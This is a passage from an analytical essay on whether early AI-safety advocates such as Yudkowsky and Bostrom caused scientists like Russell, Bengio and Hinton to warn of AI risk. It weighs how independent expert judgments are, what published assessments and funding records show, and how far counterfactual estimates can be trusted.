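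The formula treats experts who separately read the same evidence like experts who copy each other, but a listener shouldn't. Suppose that a piece of evidence points the right way nine times in ten, and that an expert reads it correctly eight times in ten. He is right 74% of the time, including the few cases in which he misreads misleading evidence. If five experts read it separately and go with the majority, they are right 85% of the time. More readers would bring them closer to 90% but not above it, because the evidence itself is misleading one time in ten. If one expert reads it and the other four copy him, all five are right 74% of the time.

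Hinton and Bengio formed fairly independent judgments of the chatbots, since each compared them with his own idea of what machines couldn't do. Hawking's example of the flooded anthill seems to be copied from Tegmark's, so it adds almost nothing to the argument about goals. Bengio's acceptance of Russell's argument was partly independent, because he tried to find a rebuttal. Listeners can also often examine shared evidence themselves instead of relying on the experts.

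The effective number therefore measures how heavily to discount the five, but not how likely they are to be right. *The Phases of Hierarchy* (2026) gives an example in which the members of a group sometimes all copy one answer and otherwise judge independently. The majority responds more and more sharply to the evidence as the group grows, even though the effective number can't rise above 1/r.

### What others have concluded

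Published verdicts on the early advocates are mostly favourable, but few address what would have happened without them. Quillette's *‘Superintelligence,’ Ten Years On* (2024), which doubts that AI will cause a catastrophe, says Bostrom's book did more than any other to move concern about AI safety from "silly" to "serious". That only compares the book with other books, so it could be true even if the book hastened the change by only a few months. The claim is also about respectability, and greater respectability might have made many scientists slightly more willing to speak without persuading any of these five.

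The most detailed favourable account comes from an interested party, the University of Oxford. Its case study *AI: Alignment, Policy and Governance*, written for Britain's 2021 review of university research, claims there was a "distinct lack" of rigorous academic and mainstream work on the subject before the book. It also says that the book had sold more than 250,000 copies and that dozens of people had said in public that it changed their view of the risk. Naming an eminent scientist among them would have strengthened Oxford's case, but the study names none of the five.

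The best evidence for the influence of *Superintelligence* is the funding that followed it. The head of Open Philanthropy listed the book among the things that convinced him AI risk was important, and the foundation had committed about $115 million to the subject since 2015. Some of that money paid for Russell's research centre and Bengio's early work on safety, so the book may have done more to help the two men work on the danger than to make them fear it.

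Russell credited Bostrom's book with influencing others. In MIT Technology Review's *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, he and Allan Dafoe, who later led AI governance research at Bostrom's institute, answered Etzioni's complaints about the book. They attributed its impact to its clear explanation of the problem rather than its surveys of when AI would arrive. Sandberg, who worked for Bostrom, makes the fairly modest claim that the book "helped spark a global conversation" and warns that his history of the institute is not unbiased.

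In the short online post *evalu's Shortform*, evalu credits Yudkowsky and his circle with a "huge counterfactual impact" because they tied AI safety to careful reasoning, but can easily imagine the subject catching on without them. This fits the estimates above that most of the five would have spoken out anyway. Sceptics have asked similar questions about the advocates' successors. Commenters on *The AI People Have Been Right a Lot* disagree over whether the AI safety community made research into the inner workings of AI systems start earlier or grow faster. Even if it did neither, that would be little evidence about whether the early advocates influenced Russell in 2013.

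### Whether such estimates can guide anything

Many historians would distrust all of this. The yearly chances are guesses, and a world without Yudkowsky or Bostrom might have differed from ours in ways nobody can list. Another writer might have made the subject respectable sooner, or a crank might have discredited it for a generation. A donor can't use a range of two to seven years for Russell to decide whether to credit the advocates with three years or six.

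But a wide range can still rule out extreme claims. The claim that Russell would never have spoken out without the advocates requires a very low chance that he would have done so in any given year. Even for him to have at most a 50% chance of speaking out by October 2026, the yearly chance would have to stay below about 5.4% from April 2014 onward, including the years after ChatGPT. That is hard to believe, because he had already raised the question in his textbook.

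The opposite claim, that the advocates made no difference to any of the five, also requires strong assumptions. Russell would have had to drop his reassurance without reading Omohundro or Yudkowsky, Tegmark to found his institute when he did without Tallinn, and Bengio to sign a letter in March 2023 without ten years of arguments from Krueger and Russell. If each of these had a 50% chance and was independent of the others, the chance of all three would be one in eight.

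Refusing to estimate doesn't avoid the problem, because anyone who credits the advocates with alerting the scientists, or dismisses them as irrelevant, has already assumed an answer. It would be better to replace the guesses with data. A researcher could list a hundred eminent computer scientists who had no known contact with the advocates in 2014 and count how many had warned of an AI catastrophe by the time ChatGPT came out. If ten had, the yearly chance of such a scientist starting to give warnings would be a little over 1%. Russell's chance would surely have been higher, given what he had already written, but a rate that low would make an estimate of 30% much harder to defend.
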